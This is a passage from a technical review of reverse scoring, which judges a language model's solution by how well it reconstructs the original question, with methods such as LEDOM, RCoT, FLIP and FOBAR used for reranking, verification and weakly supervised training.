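The most informative comparison is between the prompted model and the separate forward model in the last row, because they are the same class of model and were trained on the same text. Scoring the question instead of the response adds 4.9 points, and reverse pretraining adds another 3.3.

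The extra gain from reverse pretraining is less reliable. When Yerram and colleagues reranked responses from Mixtral 8x22B, the prompted model reached 32.0%, the reverse-pretrained model 31.8% and self-scoring 30.7%. When they reranked responses from the smaller Mixtral 8x7B and compared them against the larger Mixtral's, the reverse-pretrained model reached 44.1%, self-scoring 43.6% and the prompted model 42.1%. The standard errors of the raw win rates are 1.2 to 1.5 points, so some of these differences could be noise. Prompting therefore seems a sensible default for anyone who doesn't already have a reverse-pretrained model.

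AlpacaEval measures what a GPT-4 judge prefers, so these results don't show that reverse scores detect invalid reasoning. A response can lose because it is off topic or leaves out part of the request, and reverse scores are well suited to catching both.

Another of their experiments, in which models had to find the sentence in a news article that best supports a given sentence of its summary, helps explain why the direction matters. When the models chose the article sentence that made the summary sentence most probable, the similarity between the two averaged 45 to 53 on a 100-point scale. When they chose the article sentence that was most probable given the summary sentence, the average fell to 9 for the forward model and 8 for the reverse-pretrained one.

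So the order in which a model reads tokens mattered much less than which text it scored. Yerram and colleagues suggest that predicting a simple text from a detailed one is easier than the opposite. I think a more basic reason is that every candidate is scored on how well it predicts the same text, as described in the previous section. In the other direction, a candidate can score highest just because it is short or uses common words.

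### LEDOM

Yin and colleagues trained LEDOM, a right-to-left language model, and applied it to mathematical reasoning. They trained versions with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, each on 435 billion tokens: 284 billion of general text, 103 billion of mathematics and 48 billion of code. Training the larger version took about 628 hours on 64 A100 GPUs.

Yin and colleagues also trained forward models with the same architecture and data. The 7-billion-parameter LEDOM does much worse than the forward model of the same size on many standard tasks, even when the prompts are reversed to suit it. It solves 1.7% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, while the forward model solves 16.8%. On the programming problems in HumanEval, the figures are 1.2% and 13.4%, and on the factual questions in TriviaQA, 39.1% and 57.3%. The gap is smaller on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation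 of a text, where LEDOM scores 62.4% and the forward model 67.1%.

These results matter less for a model used to predict questions. Given the working "She eats 3 eggs every day. 7 days in a week. 3*7 = 21", LEDOM generated a suitable question about a cat that eats 3 eggs a day. LEDOM's higher training loss is a more direct concern, though it may not be inherent to reading backwards. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) cites work in which models trained from scratch on reversed text matched the learning curves of forward models.

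Before using LEDOM as a scorer, Yin and colleagues fine-tuned it on 100,000 examples from OpenMathInstruct-2, a collection of math problems with worked solutions. They scored each solution with the weighted sum from the previous section. The forward log-probability came from the solver, and the reverse log-probability, weighted by w, came from LEDOM. LEDOM reads the solution backwards and then the problem backwards, so it can score every token of the problem in one pass.

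They use this score in two ways. In best-of-N, the solver writes N complete solutions, and they select the one with the highest score. In step-level beam search, the solver keeps several partial solutions, called beams, and proposes several next steps for each. The highest-scoring extended solutions become the new beams, and the process repeats until the beams reach a final answer. Yin and colleagues keep 4 beams and propose 3 steps for each, treating a blank line as the end of a step.

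The table shows their results with three math models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 contain competition problems, and AIME is the hardest. Each figure is the percentage of final answers that were correct.

| Solver | Method | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | Greedy | 42.0 | 81.8 | 10.0 | 12.5 |
| | Random choice | 40.7 | 81.1 | 9.0 | 18.6 |
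| | Best-of-64 | 43.6 | 84.1 | 13.3 | 27.5 |
| QwenMath | Greedy | 78.0 | 95.6 | 16.7 | 55.0 |
| | Random choice | 73.9 | 94.7 | 11.3 | 48.3 |
| | Best-of-64 | 80.8 | 96.1 | 23.3 | 57.5 |
| OpenMath2 | Greedy | 64.0 | 89.8 | 10.0 | 40.0 |
| | Random choice | 56.2 | 87.1 | 10.0 | 24.8 |
| | Best-of-64 | 65.0 | 91.0 | 16.7 | 40.0 |
| | Beam search | 65.4 | 91.8 | 6.7 | 42.5 |

(Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. Random choice picks one of the sampled solutions at random. The number 64 comes from the paper's results table, but its appendix gives 4, so it isn't clear how many candidates produced these figures.)

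Yin and colleagues highlight gains of up to 6.6 points on AIME 2024 and 15 points on AMC 2023. These amount to two more problems solved out of 30 on AIME and six out of 40 on AMC, and a gain of two problems could easily be luck. On the larger, more informative benchmarks, the gains over greedy decoding are smaller, at 5 to 14 of the 500 problems on MATH-500 and 0.5 to 2.3 points on GSM8K. Still, best-of-64 never does worse than greedy decoding in the table. It also beats random choice on MATH-500 by 2.9 to 8.8 points, so the combined score does pick out better solutions.

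It's harder to say how much of this is due to the reverse score, because the combined score also includes the solver's own probability. The table has no row for choosing among the candidates by that probability alone, so we can't separate LEDOM's contribution from the solver's.

The table also leaves out majority voting, which returns the most common final answer among the samples and is an important baseline because it needs no second model. There is no comparison with a trained verifier, a model that learns to judge solutions from labeled examples. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that a direct comparison would be difficult because verifiers need labeled training data and their method doesn't. But the LEDOM model used for scoring was trained on 100,000 worked solutions, so a verifier trained on the same problems would be a reasonable comparison.

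Beam search did slightly better than best-of-64 on three of the benchmarks, but on AIME it solved two problems where greedy decoding solved three. The difference is again tiny, but Yin and colleagues plausibly suggest that pruning can discard a partly correct solution early and that such errors compound over a long derivation. The reverse score might make this worse, because the problem is easier to reconstruct from a first step that restates it than from one that makes real progress but may mention only one of the problem's conditions.

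The benchmarks check only final answers, so the table doesn't measure whether the score can separate valid solutions from invalid ones that reach the same answer.

### A practical checklist

With any reverse model, the result depends on the context given to the model, how one handles length, how much weight the solver's own score gets, and how many candidates one can score.

The reverse model should be given all the context that accompanies the question, so that it only has to reconstruct the question. Shao and colleagues do this by supplying the text or table headers. This is harder with math word problems because the story and the question are given together, and Yin and colleagues score the whole problem.

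Scoring the whole problem can favor a spurious solution that repeats irrelevant details. Suppose the correct solution is "12 − 8 = 4" and a spurious one is "12 sold on Monday, 8 on Tuesday and 4 came back, so the answer is 4". The returns don't affect the answer, but only the spurious solution mentions them. Suppose the sentence about returns has a log-probability of −12 after the correct solution and −4 after the spurious one, while the final question has −3 and −6. If the rest of the story is about equally likely after either solution, the two sentences total −15 and −10, so the spurious solution scores higher. If the reverse model is given the story and scores only the final question, the correct solution scores higher, with −3 against −6.

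With a prompted model, the fix is to supply the story, then the solution, and then score the question. A right-to-left model normally reaches the story only after it has predicted the question, so one has to move the story next to the solution, an order the model may have seen less often in training. When a request consists of general instructions and a user's message, *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) similarly supplies the message and has the model infer only the instructions.

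It is best to work with log-probabilities throughout, because the raw probability of a long question can be extremely small. If a question has 40 tokens and each has a probability of 0.3, the whole question has a probability of about 10⁻²¹. For this reason, the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) prefers log-probabilities for long texts. Taking the log doesn't change the ranking of one question's candidates, but it can matter when the score becomes a training reward. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested rewards for reasoning that makes the reference answer more likely, and log-probability was the only version that worked well in every setup.

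Dividing the reverse score by the question's length doesn't change the ranking of that question's candidates, because all their scores are divided by the same number. But it helps when one threshold has to apply to many questions, because longer questions have lower total log-probabilities.

The solver's score is different because solutions vary in length. *JET* (2026) ranks candidate answers by total log-probability and notes that wording and token length affect the result. The usual remedy is to average the log-probability over tokens, as *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers* (2026) does when choosing among continuations of a solution.

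This example with invented numbers shows the effect on a combined score.

| | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 300 | 400 |
| Solver's log-probability per token | −0.30 | −0.28 |
| Solver's total log-probability | −90 | −112 |
| Log-probability of the 40-token question | −30 | −20 |

Solution B is better per token and also makes the question more probable, so with averages it scores higher at any weight. With totals, its length alone makes it score lower unless the weight on the reverse score exceeds 0.69. Yin and colleagues' formula uses totals. However, averaging breaks the link to mutual information, which depends on the total log-probabilities.

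The right weight for the solver's score depends on how long the solutions are, how accurate each model is, and whether one uses totals or averages. Yin and colleagues don't report the weight they used.

The right weight can depend on the metric, as a related method shows. *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) chooses among 256 translations by comparing them with one another, and weights the two directions of comparison separately. It doesn't reconstruct the source sentence, so it isn't a reverse check in the sense used here. Across 12 translation settings, increasing the weight on one direction steadily lowered the results with BLEU, which measures word overlap, but generally raised them with BERTScore, which compares meanings.

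The weight should therefore be chosen using many held-out problems that resemble the target task. If someone tries ten weights on 30 problems, the best one's score will probably be too high by a problem or two. Recording the results at w = 0 and w = 1 is also useful because they show how well each model does on its own.

Scoring each candidate takes one pass of the reverse model over the solution and the question. Yin and colleagues estimate that this takes about as much compute as generating a solution with a model of the same size. Scoring should usually be faster, because a model can process the tokens of a finished text in parallel but has to write new ones one at a time.

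They also say beam search takes less compute than best-of-64 because it scores only the active beams. However, their algorithm scores every proposed step before discarding any. With 4 beams and 3 proposals each, this takes 12 passes per step, so a ten-step solution needs more than 100.

Shao and colleagues score every member of the solution set, which has hundreds of candidates for an average WikiSQL question. But their reverse model is small, and most of their experiments ran on a single GPU with 24 GB of memory. They also need the reverse model only during training, whereas a reranker has to run it on every new question.

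All of these methods need the probabilities that a model assigns to a given text, which some commercial services don't provide. Without them, one can have the model write its best guess at the question and compare the guess with the original, as Wang, Brahman and colleagues do.

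## Writing the question out and comparing it with the original

Without token probabilities, the reverse check takes two steps. First, a model reads the solution and writes the question that the solution most plausibly answers. Then this reconstruction is compared with the original question to measure how close the two are.

Write q for the real question, q′ for a reconstruction, z for the solution and s(q, q′) for a similarity between 0 and 1. If the model reconstructs the question many times, the average similarity approaches

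Σ P(q′ | z) × s(q, q′), with the sum running over all possible questions q′.

If s is 1 for an identical question and 0 for any other, this sum is P(q | z), and its logarithm is the reverse score. But nobody could estimate it by sampling, because a model will almost never reproduce a long question word for word. A similarity that gives partial credit avoids this problem, though the result then depends on how well s can tell a harmless paraphrase from a different question.

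### Comparing condition by condition

*RCoT* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used reconstruction to correct solutions to math word problems. A single language model solves the problem, reconstructs it, compares the reconstruction with the original and revises the solution. In one example, Lana puts 72 nickels into stacks of 8, and the question is how many stacks she can make. The 2023 version of ChatGPT divided by 5 instead of 8 and answered 14.

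1. **Reconstruct.** The model reads the solution and writes a problem that would lead to it. Here, Lana wants to stack 72 nickels in piles of 5.
2. **Split.** The model lists the conditions of both problems. The original has "72 nickels" and "8 in each stack", and the reconstruction has "72 nickels" and "piles of 5".
3. **Compare the conditions.** For each original condition, the model says whether it follows from the reconstructed list. "8 in each stack" doesn't, so the solution overlooked or changed it. The model then checks each reconstructed condition against the original list. "Piles of 5" doesn't follow, so the solution made it up.
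4. **Compare what is asked.** A separate prompt asks whether both problems want the same thing in the end.
5. **Feed back the differences.** If there are any, the model receives a message that its solution is wrong, a list of the differences and a request to revise. Lana's revised answer is 72 / 8 = 9. If there are none, the original answer stands.

Step 4 could catch the copied 4 in the apple example, since that solution leads back to a question about returns. Step 3 is riskier there because the correct solution, 12 − 8, doesn't include the returned apples. The reconstruction will probably leave them out too, and the check could then report them as an overlooked condition. To prevent this, the prompt tells the model to list only conditions that matter for the calculation, but knowing which conditions matter is part of solving the problem.

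Another of their examples shows the difficulty. A series has 11 books and 17 movies, and someone has read 7 of the books and watched 21 of the movies. The question is how many more movies than books the person has finished. ChatGPT answered 17 − 7 = 10. The check found a discrepancy, but its feedback listed the size of the series among the conditions to consider, and the revised answer was again 10. When a person instead wrote feedback saying that the size of the series was irrelevant, ChatGPT correctly answered 14.

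Xue and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The table shows ChatGPT's accuracy in percent on GSM8K, AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) and SVAMP (simpler word problems).

| Version | GSM8K | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 79.0 | 51.3 | 76.7 |
| Full method | 82.0 | 55.5 | 79.6 |
| Without comparing what is asked | 80.9 | 54.6 | 79.2 |
| Without comparing conditions | 80.1 | 53.5 | 78.1 |
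| One coarse comparison of the two problems | 74.2 | 49.6 | 76.1 |
| Full comparison, but feedback says only "wrong" | 80.0 | 52.3 | 78.9 |
| No comparison, always "double-check your answer" | 79.3 | 42.7 | 77.6 |

The coarse comparison, which asks the model whether the two problems differ, did worse than no check. Xue and colleagues illustrate its weakness with a problem about splitting 9 eggs into groups of 3, which also mentions irrelevant bananas and marbles. The reconstruction grouped all the items, and the coarse comparison found no difference.

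However, a missed difference can't make accuracy lower than it would be with no check, because the original answer then stands. Accuracy can fall only if the comparison flags correct solutions and the model replaces right answers with wrong ones. ChatGPT seems to have done this easily, since simply asking it to double-check lowered its accuracy on AQuA by almost 9 points (last row). False alarms therefore do more harm when a check triggers revisions than when it only ranks several candidates, because another correct candidate may still rank first.

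ChatGPT reached 94.6% on GSM8K with feedback written by people. When that feedback gave only the verdict, without reasons, it still reached 86.3%, more than with the full automatic method, which gave reasons. So the main weakness was in finding the errors, as RCoT identified the cause of only 26 in a sample of 100.

The check also uses many tokens, about 1,830 per problem for a single run. Three runs combined by a vote averaged 84.5% over seven datasets. A plain majority vote over 30 solutions used about as many tokens and averaged 83.5%.

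### Counting shared words

FLIP, which Wang and colleagues introduce in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, uses a word count instead of this series of comparisons. The prompt contains a response, and the model's task is to infer the single instruction that would most plausibly have produced it. The instruction should cover the user's intent, the required format and any constraints, without adding anything that the response doesn't support. The model writes a short explanation and then the instruction.

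The similarity is the F1 score between the words of the two instructions. Before counting, a program puts everything in lower case and removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Precision is the share of the reconstruction's words that also appear in the original, and recall is the share of the original's words that also appear in the reconstruction. F1 is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to

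F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the original + words in the reconstruction).

If the original question is "How many more apples did the shop sell on Monday than on Tuesday?", a model might read the solution 12 − 8 = 4 and write "Find the difference between the number of apples sold on Monday and on Tuesday." Without "the", each sentence has 12 words, counting "on" twice. They share five of these words: "apples", "Monday", "Tuesday" and both uses of "on". Precision and recall are therefore both 5/12, and F1 is 0.42.

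Other reconstructions show what this number captures.

| Reconstruction | Words | Shared | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the difference between the number of apples sold on Monday and on Tuesday. | 12 | 5 | 0.42 |
| How many more apples did the shop sell on Monday than Tuesday? | 11 | 11 | 0.96 |
| How many apples did customers return to the shop? | 8 | 5 | 0.50 |
| How many more apples did the shop sell on Tuesday than on Monday? | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |

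The questions in the first two rows mean the same thing but get very different scores. The third is the natural reconstruction from the copied 4, and it scores higher than the first because it happens to start with "How many". The last reverses the question and still gets a perfect score, since F1 ignores word order.

Despite these flaws, F1 did better than the alternatives that Wang and colleagues tried. They used four small Qwen3 models to reconstruct instructions and measured how often the best of four responses got the highest score. The average was 37.4% with F1, compared with 36.1% for the meaning-based BERTScore and 31.8% when the much larger Qwen3-32B rated the similarity. When each small model rated its own reconstructions, the average was 21.0%.

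One reason they suggest is that measures of meaning are too loose. Such a measure scores "New York City" and "Los Angeles" as similar, but swapping them changes the request completely. The poor results from model ratings are consistent with RCoT's coarse comparison, where a single overall verdict on two similar texts was also unreliable.

FLIP normally uses one reconstruction per response, whereas the formula at the start of this section averages over all possible reconstructions. To justify this shortcut, Wang and colleagues assume that the reconstruction depends only on the response and that the score depends only on the original and reconstructed instructions. Both assumptions hold by design, because the model doesn't receive the original instruction and F1 doesn't use the response.

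The other two assumptions, both about the data, are that P(q′ | z) is concentrated around one most probable instruction, q\*, and that small changes to q\* barely affect the similarity. The sum is then approximately s(q, q\*), so a single sample is enough if it is close to q\*.

The assumption about small changes can fail, as in the apple table, where two phrasings of the same question score 0.42 and 0.96. The assumption about concentration fails for very short responses, because "4" could answer many different questions. Wang and colleagues intend FLIP for responses with enough detail to narrow down the instruction, and its advantage over other methods was largest on long responses. Averaging the score over several reconstructions would reduce the noise from phrasing, but it would take more computation, and the score would still ignore word order.

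The margins can be small even for long responses. One instruction in the FLIP paper's examples asked for reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. A response that gave those reasons led to a reconstruction with an F1 of 0.341, and a response about American public opinion before and after the bombings led to one with 0.318. FLIP ranked the two responses correctly, but a slightly different wording could have reversed the order.

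### Comparison with language-model judges

The usual alternative is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade responses directly. Wang and colleagues compared FLIP with three kinds of judge on RewardBench2, a benchmark where the task is to pick the best of four responses to an instruction. They used 1,313 instructions and 13 models with at most 8 billion parameters. A rating judge scores each response separately, a listwise judge picks one from all four, and a pairwise judge compares two at a time. Random choice would be right 25% of the time. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

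| Subset | Rating judge | Listwise judge | Pairwise judge | FLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 19.5 | 27.3 | 24.2 | 59.6 |
| Factual accuracy | 16.4 | 19.5 | 20.0 | 27.9 |
| Following precise instructions | 12.2 | 18.0 | 17.2 | 23.3 |
| Mathematics | 21.2 | 19.1 | 17.5 | 27.2 |
| Average | 17.3 | 21.0 | 19.7 | 34.5 |

Wang and colleagues summarize this as a 79.6% improvement over the judges, which is a relative figure. Most of the gain comes from the subset that tests staying on topic, where reverse checks are strongest. On the other three subsets, FLIP scores within 3 points of random choice.

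The judges fall below chance because the evaluation counts ties for first place and incorrectly formatted outputs as wrong, and random choice never produces either. Rating judges are prone to ties because they score on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairwise judges can produce a usable answer only if every comparison is readable and the results add up to a single winner. On average, only 65% to 79% of the judges' outputs were valid.

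Wang and colleagues argue that these failures should count, since a training or ranking system gets nothing useful from an unreadable verdict. This is reasonable for someone deciding what to deploy, but it mixes two things: how well a model recognizes good responses and how well it follows a format. They also report accuracy on valid outputs alone, where the rating judges average 26.6%, the pairwise judges 32.9%, the listwise judges 34.3% and FLIP 40.2%. FLIP's lead over the best type of judge shrinks from 13.5 points to 5.9. In mathematics it is only about 2 points. (Each method is valid on a different set of questions, so this comparison isn't perfect either.)

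In mathematics, the stronger of these small models did better as rating judges than with FLIP. The Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters both scored 35.7% as rating judges, but 29.4% and 31.0% with FLIP. The gap was larger for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, which scored 45.0% as a rating judge and 27.2% with FLIP. Larger models are better at spotting mathematical errors, but reconstructing the problem more accurately doesn't help FLIP if a wrong solution still leads back to the right problem.

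Reconstruction can still help with mathematics. Wang and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model write 16 solutions to each of 300 competition problems. A single solution was correct 23.7% of the time, and using FLIP to choose among the 16 raised this to 27.1%. When they skipped the reconstruction and chose the solution that shared the most words with the problem, accuracy fell to 22.3%, so the gain didn't come simply from favoring solutions that repeat the problem's words.

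With strong models, FLIP's advantage nearly disappears, even in checking whether responses stay on topic. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 77.7% with FLIP and 76% as a judge, and GPT-4.1 scored 75.0% and 73.4%. Wang and colleagues suggest that small models benefit more because they are better at generating text than at judging it. FLIP is therefore mainly useful when the checking model has to be small and use little compute, for instance when it scores many responses during training.

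### Hiding one number

A narrower check can catch the arithmetic errors that full reconstruction misses. The model receives the question with one number hidden, along with a candidate answer, and has to recover the hidden number. Suppose a solver answers the apple question with 12 − 8 = 5. The model is then told that the shop sold 12 apples on Monday, 5 more than on Tuesday, and has to find Tuesday's sales. It should infer 7, but the number in the original question is 8, so the answer fails. With the correct answer, 4, the model recovers 8.

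Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, have a language model write several candidate answers and combine the question with each answer into a statement, such as "Jackie has 18 apples more than Adam". They then hide the numbers in the original problem one at a time, ask the model several times to recover each one, and choose the answer that lets it do so correctly most often. On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of a 2022 OpenAI model from 60.8% to 65.1%. When they applied it on top of a majority vote, accuracy rose only from 78.0% to 78.3%.

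Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification*, simplify the check and combine it with the vote. Their method, FOBAR, keeps the question as it is, replaces one number with x, and adds a sentence that gives the candidate answer and asks for x. This avoids mistakes in rewriting the question as a statement. The score of an answer is proportional to

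(share of forward votes)^α × (share of correct recoveries)^(1−α).

The forward votes are the sampled solutions that reach the answer. The share of correct recoveries is the number of correct recoveries from that answer divided by the total across all candidates. Jiang and colleagues set α to 0.5, which gives both parts equal weight.

In FOBAR's worked example, the problem is to find the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers that add up to 69. The model answered 21 in 16 of 40 solutions and 23 in 24, so a majority vote picks the wrong answer. When the 69 was hidden and the model was given 21, it recovered 69 in all ten attempts, because 21 + 23 + 25 = 69. When given 23, it always answered 75. The score is √(0.4 × 1) ≈ 0.63 for 21 and almost zero for 23, so FOBAR picks 21.

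With standard step-by-step prompts, FOBAR raised the average accuracy of the 2022 model text-davinci-003 on six math datasets from 81.4% with a majority vote to 83.5%. It raised the original GPT-4's from 91.1% to 91.4%. A better check can help only if the model has found the correct answer at least once. In one experiment with GPT-3.5, the majority vote failed on 505 problems, and the candidates included a correct answer for 294 of them. FOBAR reduced those 294 failures to 240.

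Irrelevant numbers are a problem for these methods. Weng and colleagues give the example of someone who works 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday, where the question is how much she earns at the weekend. The Friday hours can't be worked out from any answer, so Weng and colleagues hide every number in turn instead of choosing one at random. Jiang and colleagues expect irrelevant numbers to have little effect on the ranking, because the model is unlikely to recover them whichever answer it is given.

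Recovering a relevant number can also be hard. In Ranaldi and Pucci (2025), *Exploring Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models*, GPT-3.5 recovered only 33.8% of the hidden numbers in GSM8K when given the correct answer but no examples. Adding two examples and having it rephrase the problem and refine its attempts raised this to 66.2%. A weak model's failure to recover a number is therefore only weak evidence against an answer. Comparing candidates can still be useful, since Jiang and colleagues found that correct answers led to about twice as many recoveries as wrong ones.

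Ranaldi and Pucci also hid the whole question while keeping the rest of the problem. Models produced questions close to the original when they had a worked solution, but did less well when they had only the final answer. Ranaldi and Pucci note that the material given to the models may contain critical parts of the question, which would make the task easier. High similarity alone therefore doesn't show that a model can use reconstruction to tell valid solutions from invalid ones.

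Hiding a number in the question doesn't help detect spurious solutions, because the check uses only the final answer, which is the same for all three apple solutions. Supplying the derivation wouldn't fix this, since the model could copy the hidden 8 from "12 − 8". The check is useful for new problems, where it tests whether the answer fits the numbers in the question, but not in weakly supervised training, where the correct answer is already known. Full reconstruction tests whether the derivation fits what the question asks.

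### Comparison with trained reward models

A reward model trained on many examples of good and bad responses, if one exists, is usually a better choice than FLIP. Wang and colleagues cite RewardBench2 results for a 0.6-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which scores 79.5% on staying on topic and 71.6% on mathematics. FLIP with a general model of the same size scores 65.7% and 26.3%. The scoring rules differ slightly, but not enough to explain a 45-point gap in mathematics. But the Skywork series was trained on 26 million pairs of responses, and FLIP needs no training data.

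A reward model may give a solution a high score without checking it against the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. A solver wrote several solutions to each problem, and a reward model chose one when given the right question, no question or a question from another problem. The table shows the average accuracy of the chosen solutions on four math benchmarks, in percent.

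| Solver and reward model | No selection | Right question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, Skywork 1.5B, 16 solutions | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 8B outcome reward model, 8 solutions | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

(An outcome reward model learns from whether final answers are correct. The Skywork model here also scores individual steps.)

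Removing the question lowered the Qwen solver's score by only 0.4 points. The Llama solver's score fell by 3.0 points, but about 70% of the benefit of selection remained. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly measure whether a solution is coherent and depend little on understanding the problem.

The last column complicates this conclusion, because it shows that the reward models do react to a mismatch between question and solution, at least when it is as obvious as a question from another problem. Giving them the wrong question wiped out the entire benefit for the Llama solver, while leaving the question out did less harm. Removing the question may also remove less information than it seems, since a written solution often restates much of the problem. The experiment does show that a reward model can choose well among ordinary candidates with little help from the question.

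A reward model that judges coherence is weak at ranking candidates that differ mainly in which question they answer. "8 − 4 = 4" is coherent, so the model may not score it below "12 − 8 = 4", even when only the second answers the original question. A reverse check has to take the question into account, but reward models are better suited to catching incorrect arithmetic.

When Wang and colleagues combined FLIP with the three types of judge by majority vote, average accuracy on RewardBench2 was 20.4%, compared with 34.5% for FLIP alone. The small judges had three of the four votes, so they could easily outvote FLIP when they were wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest combining FLIP with a trained reward model instead, but leave this to future work.

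## Using the reverse score in training

In training, the reverse score affects what the solver learns, whereas a reranker applies the score to finished solutions and leaves the solver unchanged. Shao and colleagues use the score to choose which solution the solver trains on. Later work with language models mostly uses reconstruction as a reward.

### The training loop

A search builds each question's solution set before training starts, and these sets then stay fixed. The loop goes through the questions as follows.

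1. Draw one solution at random from the question's solution set, in proportion to the solver's probabilities.
2. Train the reverse model to predict the question from that solution and the accompanying text.
3. Compute the reverse score of every solution in the set.
4. Train the solver on the solution with the highest reverse score.
5. After a preset number of steps, drop the reverse model and continue training the solver with HardEM.

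Steps 1 to 4 are the alternation that follows from the mutual-information objective.

In the apple example, the solver's earlier probabilities were 0.02 for 12 − 8, 0.05 for copying the 4 and 0.03 for 8 − 4, so the chances of drawing them in step 1 are 20%, 50% and 30%. Suppose copying is drawn. In step 2, the reverse model learns to predict "how many more apples on Monday than on Tuesday?" from the number of returns. This wrong lesson raises the question's probability given copying from, say, 0.10 to 0.11.

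In step 3, the reverse model gives the question a probability of 0.50 after 12 − 8, 0.11 after copying and 0.15 after 8 − 4. The solver therefore trains on 12 − 8. If this raises the solver's probability of 12 − 8 to 0.03 and barely changes the others, the chance of drawing 12 − 8 next time rises from 20% to 27%. The reverse model then trains on the correct solution more often.

A reverse model can score the correct solution highest even if it trains mostly on spurious ones. Suppose one pass through the data draws 500 solutions that copy a number, spread evenly over ten kinds of question, and 100 that subtract one day's sales from another's, half of them for "how many more" questions. The reverse model has then trained on "how many more" 50 times with copying and 50 times with subtraction. That is 10% of the copying solutions but 50% of the subtractions, so subtraction is much better evidence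 for a "how many more" question. The first few choices are less reliable because the reverse model has had little training by then.

The loop can't choose a solution that the search missed. Shao and colleagues cite a DROP question about how many touchdowns Brady threw. The solver has to count them, but the data doesn't mark which mentions to count, so the solution set may not contain the right solution. *Neural Symbolic Reader* partly solves this by adding the solver's own solutions to the sets during training if their answers are correct. Shao and colleagues kept the sets fixed so that all their tasks had the same setup.

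### Why the loop ends with HardEM

Shao and colleagues tuned the time of the switch on development data. It varied a lot between datasets.

| Training data | Reverse model chooses for | Total training |
|---|---|---|
| Quasar-T | 10,000 steps | 10 passes |
| WebQuestions | 7,000 steps | 10 passes |
| DROP | 1 pass | 20 passes |
| WikiSQL | 1 pass | 15 passes |
| WikiSQL, 10,000 questions with the largest solution sets | 9 passes | 20 passes |

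(WebQuestions is another reading benchmark where the solution is a place in the text.)

In theory, the switch should do no harm. If the reverse model were perfect and the loop ran for long enough, the solver's most probable solution in each set would also have the highest reverse score, so the solver could learn nothing more from the reverse model.

In practice, the switch can help. Shao and colleagues used WikiSQL's human-written queries only for evaluation. They found that after enough training, the solver's top-ranked query in the solution set was better than the reverse model's, and they suspect the reverse model's approximation errors were the cause. A solver can plausibly become more accurate than the model that picks its training examples if that model's mistakes are scattered. For example, when most "how many more" questions come with the right subtraction and a few come with assorted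 wrong solutions, subtraction is the easiest pattern to learn.

The short time before the switch on DROP and WikiSQL suggests that the reverse score matters most early on. HardEM strengthens whichever solution the solver already ranks highest, whether it is correct or spurious, so the reverse score needs to move the correct solution to the top before the switch. In the apple example, switching after a single cycle would be too early, because the solver still gives copying 0.05 and 12 − 8 only 0.03. Switching too late would keep the solver training on the reverse model's mistakes. The largest solution sets needed nine passes, probably because they contained many more spurious solutions.

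### Selection or reward

One could use the reverse score as a reward in training instead of using it to select a solution. The solver would produce a solution, and training would make that solution more or less likely depending on its score. Shao and colleagues point out that their objective has this form, with log P(question | solution) as the reward. They avoided training this way because the reward keeps changing as the reverse model trains and can have high variance.

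The apple example shows where the variance comes from. The table uses the reverse model's probabilities from before the cycle above, and natural logarithms.

| Solution | Chance of being drawn | Reward | Reward minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 − 8 | 0.2 | −0.69 | +1.17 |
| copy the 4 | 0.5 | −2.30 | −0.44 |
| 8 − 4 | 0.3 | −1.90 | −0.04 |

Every reward is negative, because the logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a negative reward makes the drawn solution less likely, even when that solution is 12 − 8. The updates are correct only on average, because the other solutions lose more when they are drawn. Subtracting the average reward of −1.86, known as a *baseline*, makes the reward positive for better-than-average solutions and negative for worse ones. But a solver that draws one solution at a time has to estimate this average,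 and it still draws the correct solution only a fifth of the time.

Selection avoids these problems when the whole solution set is available. It scores every member and always makes the best one more likely. It also depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't matter that long questions have lower log-probabilities than short ones.

A disadvantage of selection is that it ignores how close the scores are. If two solutions have reverse probabilities of 0.34 and 0.33, the solver trains on the better one as if it were certainly correct, while a reward would treat them almost equally. Selection also can't compare every possible solution when solutions are free-form text. One could still sample several chains of reasoning, discard those with wrong answers and train on the remaining one with the highest reverse score, but the language-model methods below don't do this.

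### The variational autoencoder comparison

Shao and colleagues tested a method that uses reconstruction as a reward. Cheng and Lapata introduced it in 2018 for turning questions into database queries. It is based on the *variational autoencoder*, a model that encodes its input as a hidden variable and then reconstructs the input from that variable. In this method, the input is the question and the hidden variable is the solution.

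The training objective has two parts. One raises the probability of all the solver's own solutions that reach the right answer. The other, with a weight of 0.1, uses reinforcement learning with the reward

log P(question | solution) − log P(solution | question).

The first term is the reverse score. The second is the solver's own log-probability, so subtracting it favors solutions to which the solver currently assigns low probability. To reduce the variance, Shao and colleagues used the average reward of five sampled solutions as a baseline. They trained in three stages on DROP and measured F1, the overlap between predicted and correct answers.

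| Stage | What the solver trains on | F1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | HardEM with a confidence threshold | 72.35 |
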